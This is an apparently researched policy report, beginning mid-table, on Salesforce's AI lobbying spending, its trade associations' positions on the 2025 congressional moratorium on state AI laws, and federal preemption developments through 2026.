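| Microsoft | $10.1 million |
| ByteDance | $8.3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million |
| Salesforce (from Legis1) | $3.88 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million |
| Snap | $1.02 million |
| X | $720,000 |

Amazon and Apple, which are not among the eight, also outspent Salesforce. In the third quarter Amazon spent $4.4 million and Apple $2.5 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), while Salesforce spent $760,000. Even in the second quarter, Salesforce's highest-spending, Google spent more than twice as much, $3.2 million according to Axios (2025). Small differences between companies mean less, because the form lets each company choose among three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from tax law.

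Other business software companies make a fairer comparison than Meta, and several hired more lobbyists than Salesforce. In Tanglis and O'Grady's ranking of the organisations with the most lobbyists working on AI in 2025, Adobe had 48, SAP's American business 32 and Oracle 30. Salesforce is not in the ranking, whose lowest entries had 28. The counts include people who also worked on other subjects, so they do not measure effort on AI alone.

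Salesforce was one of many organisations that lobbied on AI. More than 1,000 reported doing so in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022, and the number of lobbyists who worked on the issue rose from 1,332 to 3,570.

Salesforce's *U.S. Political Engagement Report* (2026) shows that its political action committee, which employees fund voluntarily, gave $35,000 to eight other committees in 2025. The recipients included groups tied to both parties and the Business Software Alliance's committee, but no individual candidate's campaign. The contributions therefore do not link the company to the sponsor of any particular AI or privacy bill.

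## Salesforce and the fight over blocking state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Salesforce appears to have taken no public position. Most of the large trade associations it pays supported the moratorium, but the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies like Salesforce most directly, did not endorse it.

### From the moratorium to late 2026

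The moratorium began in the House version of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority only if each provision bears directly on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made accepting the moratorium a condition of receiving federal funds. The committee's *ICYMI*, a list of supporters' statements, describes a $500 million programme that states could decline. States that joined could keep laws not specific to AI, such as those on privacy and children's online safety.

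Some Republicans called the measure a giveaway to the biggest technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Cruz agreed on a compromise with one sceptic, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but it soon collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The law firm Roth Jackson described the outcome as dramatic in *Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025).

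In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That attempt failed too. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to draft a law overriding conflicting state AI laws, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

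In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". States would keep their general powers to protect children and prevent fraud, and could still set rules for their own use of AI, as Morrison Foerster notes. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, welcomed the request as exactly what was needed.

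In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would probably matter less to Salesforce than the 2025 moratorium, because states could still regulate how a bank uses a lending agent.

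Meanwhile, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported new state bills on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risk. Legislators had also retreated from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias in their systems. Salesforce had included no such duty for developers in its white paper, so the states were moving towards the company's position on this point without federal preemption.

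By late October, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and a court fight over Colorado's law was under way, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from the small website Addicting Info. A month later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still contesting the federal efforts, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

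### The case for a moratorium and the case against

Business groups made their main argument in a letter to Senate leaders on June 9, 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its co-signers counted more than 1,000 AI bills in states and localities that year. They argued that conflicting rules would most hurt small businesses, which cannot afford to work out what each state requires. They also said that strict states would in effect regulate the others, because companies prefer to build one product for the whole country. They argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to write national rules.

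The Chamber offers weak evidence of the burden on small businesses. It cites its own finding that 25% of small business owners avoid AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues", but those could include copyright, contracts or federal law. The argument about strict states is stronger because a software company may well find it cheaper to follow the toughest rule everywhere, though whether that is bad depends on the rule.

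Opponents objected that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. House California Democrats (2025) called it sweeping in a June 5 letter to Senate leaders opposing it. The National Conference of State Legislatures called it "a clear overreach" that endangered children's privacy and safety, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

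Suppose a bank in Colorado uses an Agentforce agent to rank loan applications. The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 gave developers and deployers duties to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending. The moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing those duties. Fair lending law, which applies whether or not the bank uses AI, would still have protected applicants, but they might never have learned that software had ranked their applications.

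The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Congress would have used the time to legislate. Its record on privacy is discouraging, as the ADPPA and the APRA both failed despite support from senior members of both parties. A moratorium would also have spared companies the patchwork of state laws they complain about, removing much of their reason to press for a federal law. Supporters could answer that the moratorium's expiry would give Congress a deadline, though that deadline would be ten years away.

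The Chamber wanted state AI laws blocked before a national standard existed, but a group can want a national standard and still oppose that. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

### Salesforce's own position

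In its public statements, Salesforce sided with neither supporters nor opponents of blocking state AI laws. It asked for federal AI rules, but its 2024 white paper did not include overriding state AI laws among its main recommendations. Ed Britan, its head of global privacy, accepted some preemption when he testified in 2023, but he was discussing the ADPPA, which would have replaced state privacy laws with federal rights. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

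Salesforce's interests also leave its position unclear. A ten-year moratorium would have spared the company the cost of complying with different state AI laws. But Hugh Gamble, its vice president for federal government affairs, had argued in 2023 that a lack of rules might deter cautious customers from buying AI, and the moratorium could have made that problem worse.

The White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The government published 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, a page run by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. It is unclear whether Salesforce sent one. Its lobbying reports show that it lobbied on the plan, but it could have done so in meetings without submitting a comment.

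Salesforce's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025, when the moratorium was before Congress, does not show whether the company lobbied on it. Salesforce listed H.R. 1 only under taxation, for "Tax Issues; R&D Expensing". Its AI entry reads "Artificial Intelligence/Agentic AI, including the development of the federal government's AI Action Plan". The word "including" means the entry could also cover other AI topics, such as the moratorium.

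The same two lobbyists, Gamble and Charles McCray III, handled both subjects and contacted both houses of Congress about each. So they were discussing the tax provisions of H.R. 1 with Congress in the same months that members were arguing over its AI moratorium, and the moratorium may well have come up.

Salesforce's filings also provide weak evidence against a major campaign, because they don't list H.R. 1 under AI. The Lobbying Disclosure Act asks filers to list bill numbers as far as practicable, and Salesforce plainly knew this one. If its lobbyists had worked hard on the moratorium, the bill should have appeared there as well. The evidence is weak because many filers describe their work loosely.

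### The associations Salesforce pays

Companies often leave controversial requests to their trade associations. Salesforce publishes its association dues in broad bands, along with the part of each payment that goes to "non-deductible expenses", which are mainly lobbying and political costs.

Among these associations, the Chamber "strongly" supported the moratorium. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) urged senators to prioritise the AI provision in a statement quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, but focused on the $500 million for AI infrastructure and the need for a predictable national framework. TechNet, a group of technology executives, praised Cruz and Blackburn for their compromise, which it described as a pause on state laws about developing AI models.

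The Business Software Alliance (BSA) was more careful. In *BSA Statement on Proposed 'Pause' on State AI Laws*, issued on June 26, 2025, Craig Albright, its head of US government relations, explained that the pause was meant to prevent a "worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws, and said that BSA supported "clear and consistent national standards". His explanation was sympathetic, but he did not ask senators to vote for the pause.

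Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, has no clear public record on the moratorium. It was one of many organisations that commented on the AI Action Plan, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In its comments, it described its members' companies as among the world's largest developers and deployers of AI. The comments were due in March 2025, before House Republicans proposed the moratorium, so Business Roundtable could not have taken a position on it in them.

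| Association | Dues, 2023 | Dues, 2024 | Dues, 2025 | Non-deductible part, 2025 | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $230,000 | Explained its purpose, did not expressly endorse it |
| ITI | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $70,000 | Supported the Senate provision |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $250,000 or more | $100,000–$249,999 | $250,000 or more | $100,000 | Strongly supported it |
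| Business Roundtable | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $0 | Unclear |
| TechNet | $100,000–$249,999 | $100,000–$249,999 | $100,000–$249,999 | $40,590 | Supported the Cruz–Blackburn compromise |

The non-deductible part of Salesforce's BSA dues rose from $50,000 in 2024 to $230,000 in 2025. BSA lobbies on many subjects, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI lobbying. The amounts are also a poor way to compare how much associations lobby. Business Roundtable lobbies heavily although its amount is $0, perhaps because an association can choose to pay the tax on its lobbying itself.

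Salesforce also paid smaller sums to other supporters of the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Senate leaders that the moratorium was "essential to preserving America's global leadership in AI". Salesforce paid that group between $25,000 and $99,999 in 2025, but did not list it in 2023, 2024 or the first five months of 2026. In 2025 Salesforce also paid the Bay Area Council, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Indiana Chamber of Commerce, which all signed the Chamber's letter. To show the value of AI, the letter cites a Salesforce survey in which 91% of small and medium-sized businesses using AI expected it to raise their revenue. The citation is not evidence that Salesforce agreed with the letter.

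Salesforce also gave money to an opponent of blocking state AI laws, the National Conference of State Legislatures. In 2025 it gave $30,000 to the conference and $40,000 to the conference's foundation. The trade associations' positions are weak evidence of what Salesforce wanted, but they are better evidence than the conference's position because the associations represent their members' interests, while the conference represents legislatures.

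Salesforce says in its political engagement reports, including the December 2025 edition, that it does "not always support all of the public positions" of its associations. This disclaimer is general, and the company does not name any position it rejects. It also says that it reviews its memberships at least once a year, and it was still paying all five of the large associations in 2026, so their stance on the moratorium was evidently not a reason to leave.

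### BSA in Congress and in Illinois

BSA has set out its views on AI law in more detail than the other associations. On September 12, 2023, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee, "Do not wait." In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023), she said that best practices were not enough and asked for a law on high-risk uses of AI. The law would have required companies to run risk management programmes, assess the impact of those uses every year and certify publicly that they had complied.

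Congress did wait, and by 2026 BSA was also working with the states. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) told an Illinois Senate subcommittee on April 9 that a "single, national law" would be most effective, but acknowledged that states were taking the lead. She wanted Congress alone to regulate the safety of the most advanced models, but advised Illinois on how to write its own law for high-risk uses such as decisions on housing and jobs. She supported risk management programmes and impact assessments, but opposed mandatory outside audits because she considered the auditing profession immature. Her list of requirements did not include the public certification that Espinel had proposed.

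Pensyl also wanted only the state attorney general to enforce the law, which would prevent individuals from suing under it. On two Illinois privacy bills, she opposed letting controllers object before a processor hires a subcontractor. A bank, for example, could have objected before Salesforce passed its applicants' records to another supplier. She argued that allowing objections would delay urgent security work, but it would also burden BSA's members.

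BSA's position differs from what Salesforce or its chief executive has said on at least two points. BSA wants developers as well as deployers to assess high-risk systems, so Salesforce would itself have to assess the loan-sorting agent. In its white paper, Salesforce gave that duty only to the bank. Pensyl also called product liability "a poor fit" for AI, five months before Marc Benioff suggested that it could be used to hold AI makers to account. BSA had 44 members by then, including Microsoft and OpenAI, so Salesforce would not necessarily agree with all of its testimony.

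In July 2026 the Business Software Alliance asked Congress to set a national AI standard and "preempt corresponding state requirements". The word "corresponding" suggests that a federal rule would displace state rules on the same subject, while the 2025 moratorium would have displaced them without any federal rule to replace them. Of all the associations' positions, this is the closest to what Britan accepted for privacy.

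### California and Colorado

There is little sign that Salesforce opposed AI bills in California, its home state. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Salesforce* page, part of a database of state politics, lists testimony on the company's behalf in 2023 and 2024 at hearings on education, energy and natural resources. It shows no position on an AI bill. The only position it records is support for a bill on computer science teaching, which it attributes to a witness who was speaking personally.

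Salesforce may still have taken part in California's AI debates. The database relies on public testimony and letters to committees, and may not include all of them. The company could also have spoken privately to legislators or left the lobbying to the California Chamber of Commerce, to which it pays dues.

Colorado would be a better test because lobbyists there must report whether they support, oppose, want to amend or are only monitoring a bill, which federal reports don't show. It is unclear whether Salesforce registered a position on the state's 2024 AI law.
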